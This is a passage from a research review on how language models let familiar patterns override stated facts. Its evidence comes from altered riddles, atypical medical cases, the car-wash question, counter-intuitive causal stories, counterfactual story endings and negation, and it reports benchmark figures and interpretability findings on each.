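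The objection is stronger for some changes than for others. Typing 15 instead of 13 takes one wrong key, so the altered chameleon puzzle could easily be a slip, but nobody adds "permanently infertile" to the rabbit problem by accident. In another question, Jang and colleagues stated outright that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated that sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

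Even when a user has probably misstated a famous puzzle, it is better for a model to answer the question as written and mention the famous version than to silently solve that version instead. This would help both users who meant what they wrote and users who made a mistake. Models had little opportunity to do this in the riddle experiment because the prompt required one definitive answer.

To test the objection that the models were mainly correcting supposed slips in the problems, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. If the objection were right, this should have removed most of the errors. Average accuracy on the altered text problems rose only from about 21% to 26%, roughly a tenth of the drop from the originals. o1 improved more, from 29.9% to 41.0%, but remained far below its 86% on the originals.

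The guarantee was an imperfect test because 32 of the altered problems had no solution, and a promise that nothing is wrong with the question could encourage a model to look for an answer that doesn't exist. The true effect on the solvable problems may therefore be larger than 5 points. The prompt also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and the researchers noticed that models became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, some questioned the definition of fairness and gave no clear answer.

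Jang and colleagues got a similar result from prompts stating that the problem contained no typographical errors. Three versions of this hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

These tests do not show how many of the original errors came from charitably assuming that the user had made a mistake, because a model that gives too little weight to a changed condition might also give too little weight to a guarantee that the change is not a mistake. But most of the errors remained even after the user had ruled out a mistake, when assuming one was no longer reasonable.

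Fascendini and colleagues reply that models fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. This works against the argument that an inventive answer is a good bet because riddles usually need one. It works less well against the argument about slips, because a model that corrects a typing error may have checked the content and treated it as a mistake. The models' answers could help test this, since a model that was only correcting slips would give the original riddle's answer and have no reason to invent a new trick for the altered one. But the researchers counted both kinds of answer as inventive, so the published figures cannot separate them.

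Rewording the puzzles isolates the effect of the template, but it also cannot show whether following the template was reasonable. A story about football fans has no famous original to restore, so a model that sensibly corrects slips would also do better on it.

### Patients who do not fit the usual pattern

Medical cases also follow templates, and misreading one can do more harm than misreading a riddle. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes 100 multiple-choice questions that pair familiar clinical cues with a detail that defeats the usual conclusion. In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, which textbook cases often link to bleeding in the brain. This patient has no brain, so such a bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible and cited the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording as a reason,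 although anyone without a brain would have an abnormal recording.

This is a clear override, but other questions in the set test something else. In 53 of them, one option is to seek more information before acting, and some errors come from deciding too early. In another question, o1 followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful blood pressure reading and suggested doing so on the patient's forehead, with a special cuff that does not exist. The researchers count this as both a hallucination and a failure of common sense.

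The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52% correctly, o1 answered 48%, and five physicians averaged 66%. The gap was statistically significant but smaller than the gaps on altered riddles. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those 20, and in some of these cases it appears to have followed a constraint that most of the physicians missed.

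The models also tended to repeat their wrong answers. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. The leading models were overconfident by this measure, so repeating a question would often fail to expose an error. The study did not test the same medical logic in unfamiliar wording, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025. It is evidence that models can make this kind of error, but a poor guide to how often current models do.

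### The car wash, where nobody states the condition

The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash is a boundary case, because a model that answers "walk" misses an implied condition rather than overriding a stated one. The question became popular in February 2026, and in a test that month only five of 53 models answered it correctly every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used it to measure how much a condition changes a model's preference. They took seven open models and calculated

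s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive score favours walking. They then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

In all seven models, scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as those for the coffee shop, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. If a model had treated the need for the car as decisive, distance would have made no difference, and its score for the car wash would have stayed at about the same level below zero. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the need for the car divided the odds of walking by between about 7 and 24,000.

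For six of the models, even that was too little. At 100 metres, they still favoured walking by an average of 2.2 to 13.8, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the right answer with a shift of only 2.5 because it had hardly any preference for walking. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was +0.9, and the shift lowered it to −1.6, which favours driving by about 5 to 1.

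These measurements fit the idea that the effects of a familiar pattern and a contrary condition add up in log-odds, and that the condition can influence the answer without deciding it. They also show that a correct answer may be due more to a weak pattern than to a strong grasp of the condition. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first.

To test stronger models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in pairs, where a small edit removes the hidden condition. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. They tested the July 2026 versions of ten models at default reasoning settings. When the condition applied, the models chose the action it required in 80% to 100% of trials. When it did not apply, they still chose that action in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but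 it acted on one that didn't in 18% of trials. Scoring only the scenarios where the condition applied would have hidden these mistakes and made some prompts seem to fix the problem.

The models still made the kind of error seen in the car wash problem. In scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, they chose correctly only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving, the correct answer, 46% of the time on average.

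In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates on 1,145 questions that hide an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models they tested, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had already answered wrongly, so these rates don't represent everyday use. In 21.7% of its answers, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but went along with the plan anyway.

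Li and colleagues also tried stating the hidden condition, which turns a boundary case into a test of whether models use a stated fact. One version added that a couch was far too heavy to carry, and a comparison version added an equally long but irrelevant remark about the colour of its cover. Stating the condition improved Llama 4 Scout's choices by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant remark did, GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 and Qwen3-32B's by 11. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, and most of them had little room to improve because they already inferred the condition nearly every time.

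## Stories in which events run against expectation

A story can depart from what usually happens over several sentences rather than in a single detail. A model may then answer a question as if the usual events had happened, or continue the story in a way that contradicts an event already described. Either mistake can be an override, but choosing a conventional ending is not one if the text leaves the ending open.

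### Turning causal chains into stories

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether models can tell what causes what in a story. They had a model invent events, then linked some into a chain in which each event causes the next. For each link, the model wrote one sentence making clear that the second event would not have happened without the first. This produced about 2,500 stories. Some of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen stories without seeing the chains and recovered the correct order in 98, so people could follow them. The models being tested then had to say whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly, for ten pairs of events per story.

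In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The forward and reverse versions of the story state the same causes in different orders. The forward version mentions the events in the order they happen. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser, then explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and ends with the exhibition that led to the tasting.

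GPT-4o, which produced the main results, did very well on forward stories but worse on reverse ones, and its accuracy on the reverse ones tended to fall as the chains got longer. Yamin and colleagues chart these results without listing the percentages. The reverse stories go against a general habit of storytelling, in which causes usually come before their effects. They don't conflict with a particular well-known story, because none runs from an exhibition to a fundraiser, so the errors are probably not overrides in the strict sense.

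### A stressful job that makes someone happier

To create stories that contradict ordinary expectation, the researchers asked for "anti-causal" pairs, in which an event has the opposite of its normal effect. In one pair, a stressful job increases happiness. In another, a lack of sleep improves cognitive function. They put the first event of each pair in the first half of a chain and the second event in the second half:

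stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function

In the resulting story, a woman's demanding job leaves her chronically short of sleep. The lack of sleep makes her euphoric and unusually cheerful at work, and her happiness then seems to improve her thinking. To decide whether the job caused her happiness, a reader has to combine two facts from the story, that the job caused the lack of sleep and that the lack of sleep caused the happiness. Together they imply that it did, but general knowledge suggests that it didn't, because stressful jobs usually make people less happy.

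GPT-4o did well on stories in which cause and effect matched its expectations and poorly on anti-causal stories, in which they did not, although the researchers told both kinds in forward order. Errors were again more common in longer stories. Asking the model to reason step by step did not solve the problem, and neither did giving it three worked examples, even though one ran in reverse and another had growing plants reduce the oxygen in the air.

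Most of these errors look like true overrides, because the story states both links and the wrong answer matches general knowledge. The stories with ordinary causes also act as a control, because they require the model to join links in the same way. One weakness is that the prompt's instruction to use the story "as context" did not specify that the story took priority over general knowledge.

### Chains built from real sentences

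In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues closed that gap by asking what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative". They took cause-and-effect claims from CauseNet, a large collection drawn from Wikipedia and other web pages, and joined them into chains of three to nine events. They then made two versions of a story from each chain, one with sentences written by GPT-4o and one with sentences taken from the web pages.

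A pair of events counted as a conflict if the model, without seeing the story, answered no when asked whether the first event typically affects the second and yes when asked whether such an effect would be atypical. One example was streambank erosion leading to higher prices. Only about 5% of the relations in CauseNet met both conditions. The researchers collected 100 stories that contained such a pair and 100 that did not, all in forward order.

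| Story and pair of events | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Answer from an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sentences, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o's sentences, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

With direct answers, a conflict lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on GPT-4o's sentences and by 39 on the web sentences. Step-by-step reasoning recovered only about 6 points in each case. A general tendency not to report causes is unlikely to explain the drop, since accuracy was high without a conflict. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models tended to make the opposite error, reporting causes that were not there.

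The lower scores on the web stories are weaker evidence than they appear, because the stories join sentences from unrelated pages. In one story, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and the next sentence calls "these accidents" the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. A careful reader might well doubt that both sentences are about the same accidents. Conflicting events may also tend to be further apart in their chains, which would make an indirect effect harder to see even if it were not surprising. The published averages do not separate the effect of distance from the effect of surprise.

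### Answering from the graph alone

The last column of the table shows the remedy that worked. The researchers gave the model the story and a shuffled list of its events, and asked it to arrange them all into a single causal chain, a simple kind of causal graph. They took the answer from the chain without asking the model anything else. If the chain placed the stressful job before the happiness, the answer was yes.

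With this method, GPT-4o did as well on reverse stories as on forward ones, and about as well on anti-causal stories as on ordinary ones. Its direct answers about reverse stories often disagreed with the chain it had extracted from the same text. So the model could recover the relations from the story, but often did not use them when answering directly.

The researchers also tried giving the model both the extracted chain and the story before asking the question. On reverse stories, the whole improvement disappeared. They suggest that building a chain forces the model to work through all the events, whereas seeing the story again lets it fall back on the order in which the events are told. On anti-causal stories, the chain alone also did far better than any prompt that included the story.

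Some of this advantage comes from the format. A single chain containing every event links each pair causally in one direction or the other, so the model cannot give the tempting answer that a stressful job has nothing to do with happiness. The anti-causal stories also mention their events in causal order, so copying that order produces a perfect chain. The method also worked on the reverse stories, where this shortcut would fail. However, Yamin and colleagues did not test stories that were both reversed and anti-causal.

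The method also requires someone to know which events matter and that they form a chain. In some of the CauseNet stories, one event caused several others or several events caused one. Accuracy was somewhat lower on these stories, and extracting a graph did not clearly improve it.

### Evidence from newer models

The experiments also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and all the models date from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on the leading models of 2026, but some newer studies test parts of the same ability.

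The closest study on the order of telling concerns time rather than cause. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 stories and asked five low-cost models how every pair of events in a story was related in time. In one example, a late sentence reveals that a job application had been shortlisted in July, before an interview described much earlier in the story.

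DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy on simple before-and-after pairs fell from about 91% to 92% down to 74% only when the story and the accompanying list of events both put the later event first. GPT-6-Luna scored 71% on the same kind of pair. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did badly whenever the list was out of order, whatever the order in the story, so it may have relied on the list. These figures cover only the pairs that the models answered in a usable format, which for GPT-6-Luna was fewer than half. The researchers also had not measured how well human annotators agree on the answers. Still, the models had reasoning mode on, which evidently does not remove the effect of order in models of this class.

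*METER* (2026) tested events that contradict expectation by asking what would follow if something in a passage were different. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B often chose answers that conflicted with the consequence the passage required. The error analysis covers only these two models, and some of their wrong answers introduced unfounded claims rather than familiar ones.

### Strange objects in ordinary stories

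Other evidence shows models handling unusual content well. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer, and the question is where the bookmark is. Harder versions had up to four objects moving between four places.

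The researchers then replaced the ordinary objects with invented ones, such as a "rint", or with improbable ones, such as a squid, a cathedral or justice. The models gave the stories with improbable objects probabilities 100 million to 10 quadrillion times lower than those of the ordinary stories, so the probabilities clearly reflected the strangeness. Yet every model family's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its accuracy on the ordinary stories.

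When the test compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, even a small Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy, and the 12-billion-parameter version reached 89.6%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level of difficulty. People averaged 79.3% when choosing between two answers and 75.3% when writing their own, though they had only 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond.

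The result on the tidying stories rules out the broad claim that models lose track of a story whenever its content is unusual. It does not conflict with the results on anti-causal stories, because the tidying stories contain almost no familiar pattern that could override the stated facts. Training data doesn't teach a model whether a cathedral belongs in the drawer or the basket. The template therefore contributes roughly zero to the log-odds, and even a lightly weighted fact can decide the answer. A better test of overrides would be a story in which milk is moved from the fridge to a bookcase, followed by a question about where the milk is, because the familiar pattern would favor the wrong answer, "fridge".

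The task is also much simpler than following a plot. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that larger models still do worse than people at finding plot holes in longer stories.

### Fairy tales with the genders swapped

Fairy tales set up strong expectations about who does what. In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023) took *FairytaleQA*, a set of 278 tales with questions for children, and swapped gendered words such as "princess" and "prince" but kept the characters' names. Cinderella, for example, became "he". They made the swaps in the stories, questions and answers, so a model that followed the text should have done equally well on both versions.

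The researchers fine-tuned two older models, T5 and BART, on the original tales and scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. T5 scored 65.3 out of 100 on the original test and between 62.7 and 64.4 on the swapped ones, depending on how they made the swaps. BART's results were mixed, and it scored higher on some swapped versions than on the original. Fine-tuning T5 on an even mix of original and swapped tales raised its scores on the swapped tests by less than 1 point.

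Differences this small could easily come from mistakes in the swapped text. One method split "didn't" in two, treated "didn" as a gendered word and replaced it with "dida". The simplest method, a fixed dictionary of word pairs, produced the smallest drop, 0.9 points. Chance and colleagues found explicit gender bias in very few of the answers they examined that had changed a lot. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that gender expectations disrupt comprehension, at least when the story and question agree about who the characters are.

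Chance and colleagues saw a clearer failure while preparing the test. They used GPT-3.5 to make some of the gender swaps and told it to change only gendered words. In one tale a male character fights in a war, but GPT-3.5 changed the character to a woman who avoids going. The model replaced a stated event with one that fits a stereotype, which can also happen when models write new stories. They do not report how often GPT-3.5 made this kind of change.

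### Changing one event and keeping the ending

Rewriting an ending tests whether a model can carry a changed event through the rest of a story. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced TimeTravel, a dataset for this test with 29,849 new endings written by people. Each item starts with a five-sentence story and a replacement for its second sentence. The task is to rewrite the last three sentences to fit the replacement, with as few edits as possible. If Pierre dresses as a werewolf for Halloween instead of a vampire, the new ending must drop his black cape, but the rest of his evening may stay the same.

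Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) returned to the task with newer models in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*. In one original story, Kimmy and her classmates land in Paris, look forward to the museums and churches, go shopping and see historical sites. In the replacement sentence, the plane crashes into the ocean and everyone on board dies. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the human rewrites repeated the original ending word for word, so the passengers still went shopping after the fatal crash and Kimmy was still very excited.

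The cheerful ending contradicts a stated fact as plainly as any wrong answer to an altered riddle, but the model could have copied it from the original story in the prompt instead of drawing on training data. Other words in the same context therefore overrode the fact about the crash. There is also little evidence that Llama had a strong prior toward a happy trip. Before fine-tuning, the same model wrote that the passengers never reached Paris, although it then described the crash a second time.

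Training for small edits is a plausible explanation. In another TimeTravel item, a father can no longer afford to buy toy blocks, so he makes them. Of the 28 words in the human rewrite, 22 come from the old ending. Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting each word of such rewrites, so copying is correct most of the time. But for Kimmy's story, where the old ending no longer fit, the human rewriters kept only fragments of it, and her parents now spend "a lot of time planning her funeral".

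The 2019 experiments support this explanation. Qin and colleagues had people rate each ending from 1 to 3 on whether it kept the details of the story's first sentence, whether it kept to the original plot and whether it fit the changed event. The table shows the plot and changed-event ratings for the larger version of GPT-2 that they tested.

| Training | Original ending in the prompt | Respects the changed event | Keeps to the original plot |
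|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | No | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| Reproducing original endings, plus changed events | Yes | 1.66 | 2.60 |
| Human rewrites | Yes | 1.82 | 2.62 |
| People, for comparison | Yes | 2.52 | 2.55 |

A model trained on human rewrites performed almost the same as one trained to reproduce the original ending. Both kept the plot but often neglected the change. The model that never saw the old ending was more consistent with the change but often told a different story. Qin and colleagues concluded that the models relied on frequent patterns in language without understanding causes. Copying from the prompt would explain their results at least as well. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on two sets of rewrites, one with small edits and one with large ones, and compare how often each version restored an ending that the change had made impossible.

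### Rewarding coherent endings

Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models without giving them human endings to imitate. For each item, the model wrote 16 endings, a second model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring endings more likely. The most successful version rewarded narrativity, which they also looked for inside networks. Here, narrativity meant the number of recognisable plot stages, such as a disruption, an attempt to repair it and a new balance.

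A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, then gave each ending three scores from 1 to 3, for avoiding contradictions, connecting events sensibly and being complete. The overall score is the lowest of the three. The last column measures how closely an ending matched the wording of the human rewrites, with 1 being an exact match.

| Model and training | Free of contradiction | Overall | Match with human wording |
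|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 2.74 | 2.08 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 2.32 | 2.26 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 2.79 | 2.55 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 2.40 | 2.32 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning | 2.78 | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 2.76 | 2.22 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 2.21 | 0.79 |
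| Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 2.79 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| Human rewrites | 2.88 | 2.81 | |

Fine-tuning made Llama and Olmo contradict themselves more, which suggests that the plane-crash ending was not an isolated case. Reinforcement learning gave the best overall scores, but it hardly reduced these two models' contradictions compared with their original versions. Most of their improvement came from better-connected and more complete endings. Only Qwen became clearly more consistent than its original version.

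The comparison also favours reinforcement learning in one respect. Its endings share almost no wording with the human ones, so these models had largely stopped making the small edits the task required. A model that doesn't preserve the old ending can more easily avoid restoring an impossible one. For Kimmy's story, the trained Llama wrote that searchers found the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean, which is consistent with the crash but keeps very little of the original plot.

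The scores come from Gemini, whose contradiction ratings correlated at only 0.34 with those of three human annotators. In a blind comparison of just 50 items, a fourth person, who was one of the paper's authors, preferred the reinforcement-trained version of Llama to the fine-tuned version 72% of the time.

For leading models, the closest evidence comes from open questions about alternative worlds, such as one in which smartphones never caught on. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 such questions to six models in *The Illusion of What If*. The prompts contain no original ending to copy, so a model that slips back into the real world is drawing on memory. Among answers that scored below 60 out of 100, the share that departed from the premise was 14.5% for GPT-5.5, 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35.5% to 38.8% for the other four. These are not overall error rates, because they exclude the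 better answers, and they count any departure from the premise, not only a return to real history. In every model's weak answers, a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its effect was more common than a departure from the premise.

### Plots that the text leaves open

If Kimmy's story stopped as her plane took off, a happy holiday would be a good ending. A model that always chose it might write dull stories, but it would not be overriding any stated fact. Tests of story writing can easily fail to separate dull endings from contradictory ones, because a conventional ending looks the same whether or not an earlier sentence has made it impossible.

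A model's correct prediction of a conventional ending is also weak evidence that it has memorised the story. For its experiments on role play, *ANIMASK* (2026) used only stories that the models showed no sign of having memorised. One check gave a model the title and a synopsis of the opening and asked for the ending. The researchers kept stories whose endings followed the conventions of their genre, reasoning that a model could guess these without having read the text.

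Questions about a story can be open in the same way. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), models read a short story that ended with a sudden loud noise and had to explain what caused it. When the story presented a possible cause as a completed action rather than one in progress, models named it less often than people did. The researchers suggest that models may rely too much on typical events or may lose track of an event mentioned early on. Either would make models different from human readers, but the story never identifies the cause, so a model that names another plausible one has not contradicted it.

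## Facts stated by negation

A text can also rule out the usual answer by denying it. If the surgeon riddle stated that the surgeon was not the boy's mother, only the word "not" would rule out the usual answer, and the rest of the sentence would still suggest it. In terms of the overshadowing law, the condition would be as short as possible relative to the words the riddle shares with the common pattern.

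About a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, according to a count that Rezaei and Blanco (2025) cite in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. But negation usually leaves a model with little basis for predicting the next words. In training text, "Madrid" often follows "The capital of Spain is", whereas almost anything can follow "The capital of Spain is not".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without "not" a model gives "Madrid" a probability of 90% and splits the other 10% equally among 100 cities. "Madrid" is then 900 times as likely as each of them. If adding "not" divides that ratio by 100, "Madrid" is still 9 times as likely as each other city. Its probability falls to about 8%, but a program that always picks the most probable answer will still write it.

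### Birds that cannot fly

Researchers described the problem in BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. In 2020, Allyson Ettinger tested it on sentences from psychology experiments and found that adding "not" had little effect on its completions. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found the same that year with pairs such as "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", which the model may both complete with "fly". In another of their examples, which Rezaei and Blanco retell, BERT completed "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

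Two faults could produce such answers. The network might fail to represent the negation, so its internal activity is much the same with and without "not". Or it might represent the negation but give it too little weight to change the answer, as in the example with 100 cities. It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which fault is responsible.

### Whether a denied answer works as a suggestion

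Kassner and Schütze also found that a stray word could skew a model's prediction, as when "Talk?" comes before "Birds can". A denial might have the same effect, because it has to mention what it denies.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested negated statements in their replication of the capitals experiment. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is not London, and then asked for the capital. "Warsaw" is correct whether the model relies on the text or on memory. They published how often each of seven Pythia models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one.

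| Model | After "is London" | After "is not London" | After "is not London" and an unrelated paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Pythia-410M | 89% | 81% | 84% |
| Pythia-1B | 84% | 68% | 51% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 27% | 83% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 9% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54% | 23% | 52% |
| Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% | 26% |

The smallest model treated a denied capital just like a suggested one. Mentioning the false city must have caused this, because without it every model preferred the true answer at least half the time. The largest model mostly preferred the true capital when the question immediately followed the denial. With a paragraph about plant cells in between, Pythia-2.8B preferred the denied city 64% of the time. The denial still had some effect, since the rate was 93% when the prompt asserted the false capital before the same paragraph.

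In these errors, the model's memory favours the right answer and the wrong one comes from the prompt, so they are not overrides. If a riddle denied its own usual solution, both the familiar template and the sentence denying it would suggest the wrong answer, such as "his mother". Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the Pythia models are too old and too small to show what a current chatbot would do.

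### Negated questions in newer models

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary questions into negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built 105,048 pairs from six datasets, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For each question a model answered correctly, they checked whether the model gave the same answer to the negated version.

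The eight models repeated their answers 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion. In tests of GPT-3 and similar earlier models, larger versions did no better with negation, or did worse, unless they had further training in following instructions, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2026 paper that reviews those tests.

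These rates probably overstate how often models misread negation in everyday use. People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear but deliberately did not require them to sound natural. Their main text does not give the reasoning settings of the two commercial models.

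GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 61% and 68% of cases on two datasets about invented people described in accompanying documents, so the repetition does not require the model to have memorized the answer. The familiar pattern in these questions may simply be that the right answer is the thing that fits the description.

Older chat models also had trouble writing accurate negated statements. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2, each with 13 billion parameters, for facts about famous people. When each fact had to contain a negation, the share of false statements rose from 26% to 59% for LLaMA-2-chat, from 26% to 72% for Vicuna and from 42% to 60% for Orca-2.

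In another task, the models had to write a true sentence from keywords such as "African Renaissance Monument, Senegal, tallest statue, not". A true sentence is possible because the monument is the tallest statue in Africa but not in the world. The models wrote something false 72% to 73% of the time, often by just joining the keywords. On multiple-choice questions containing "not", LLaMA-2 scored 62%, Vicuna 54%, and Orca-2 74%. Choosing every option would have scored 51%.

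In a fourth task, models had to reject a false "not", as in "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". LLaMA-2 corrected the mistake in 47% of prompts, Orca-2 in 40% and Vicuna in 22%. In the other cases they accepted it, for example by explaining that Saturn was the sixth largest. This error is the opposite of an override, because the models followed the text when they should have relied on memory.

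The researchers tried several remedies for this last problem on LLaMA-2. Warning the model that the prompt might be misleading reduced its errors, as did adding worked examples to the warning or asking the model to correct its own answer. Supplying web search results increased errors, apparently because the extra material made the model more likely to complete the false sentence.

Before any remedy, LLaMA-2 answered nearly all the matching true prompts correctly, but every remedy except the search results caused some errors on them. When self-correction made a right answer wrong, it usually did so by inserting a "not". The best compromise was a warning and examples of both true and false prompts. These remedies make a model more likely to treat what it reads as false, so they could make true overrides worse.

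### A negation that registers but loses

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models represent negation. The study used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair came with two possible answers, such as "frog" and "dog". The researchers tested six base models (models without later training as assistants) of about 7 billion parameters.

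The right answer had the higher score 92% to 97% of the time with "indeed", but only 45% to 58% of the time with "not". Sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moved the log-odds towards "dog" by any amount, was 95% to 98%. The models therefore almost always responded to the negation, but often too weakly to change the answer.

The low accuracy is partly due to the choice of words. Accuracy with "not" was much higher when Zhou and colleagues compared the average scores of several suitable answers on each side, instead of using a single answer for each. But their main finding does not depend on the exact rate, because it concerns what happens to the negation inside the network.

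They traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, they let the final token attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no information about the question. This raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the other prompts stayed close to normal. The later attention had apparently been promoting "frog" because of its association with "amphibian", counteracting the earlier layers.

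The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off layer using the same prompts on which they measured the gains. About a third of the answers remained wrong, so late attention cannot explain every error.

### Suppressing a concept or constructing its opposite

A network could process "not an amphibian" in two ways. It could raise the scores of animals in general and lower the scores of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a representation of the animals that remain, such as mammals, and raise the scores of words that fit it, which they call construction.

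In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, early layers moved information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then passed a combined result to the final token. The logit lens showed that this result promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In Llama, later MLP layers turned the result into specific answers.

Another language model checked the words that the middle layers promoted or suppressed most. It found words related to the negated phrase among those promoted for more than 80% of prompts, and words related to the original concept among those suppressed for more than 30%. The researchers conclude that constructing the negated meaning plays a larger role than suppressing the original concept. Both percentages may be too high, because a single related word in any of several layers was enough to count.

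Construction is harder when a concept has no natural opposite. "Not gas" suggests a solid or a liquid, but "not Madrid" leaves thousands of possible cities. Yoon and colleagues studied questions like the second, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. The question about Spain doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to retrieve it through the word "Spain". One important attention head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the negation succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer.

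Other heads increased their attention to words such as "the capital of", which kept the answer in the right category. MLP neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, then promoted particular candidates, such as "Paris". These candidates were much the same whatever answer the model had to avoid. A model that usually substitutes "Paris" would therefore probably answer wrongly if asked what is not the capital of France. Models did repeat their original answer more often when it was also their most common reply to negated questions. They also repeated it more often when they had been more confident in it.

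Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures largely to suppression that is too weak for a confident answer, but their interventions suggest that the lack of a strong alternative matters more. In failed cases, removing what the selected heads drew from words such as "Spain" changed only 5% of the repeated answers. Doubling the negation's effect on the selected neurons changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. This fits the example with 100 cities, where lowering the score of "Madrid" is not enough unless another city's score rises. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the researchers chose the neurons for their effect on the balance between the two answers, and some may also have lowered the original answer's score.

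### Failure to represent or failure to act

The evidence suggests that the base models of about 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 12B register negation but fail to act on it. "Not" almost always moved the base models' scores in the right direction. In Gemma, its effects were weaker but still present when the model repeated its answer. Interventions that strengthened the negation or weakened its competitors also corrected some errors.

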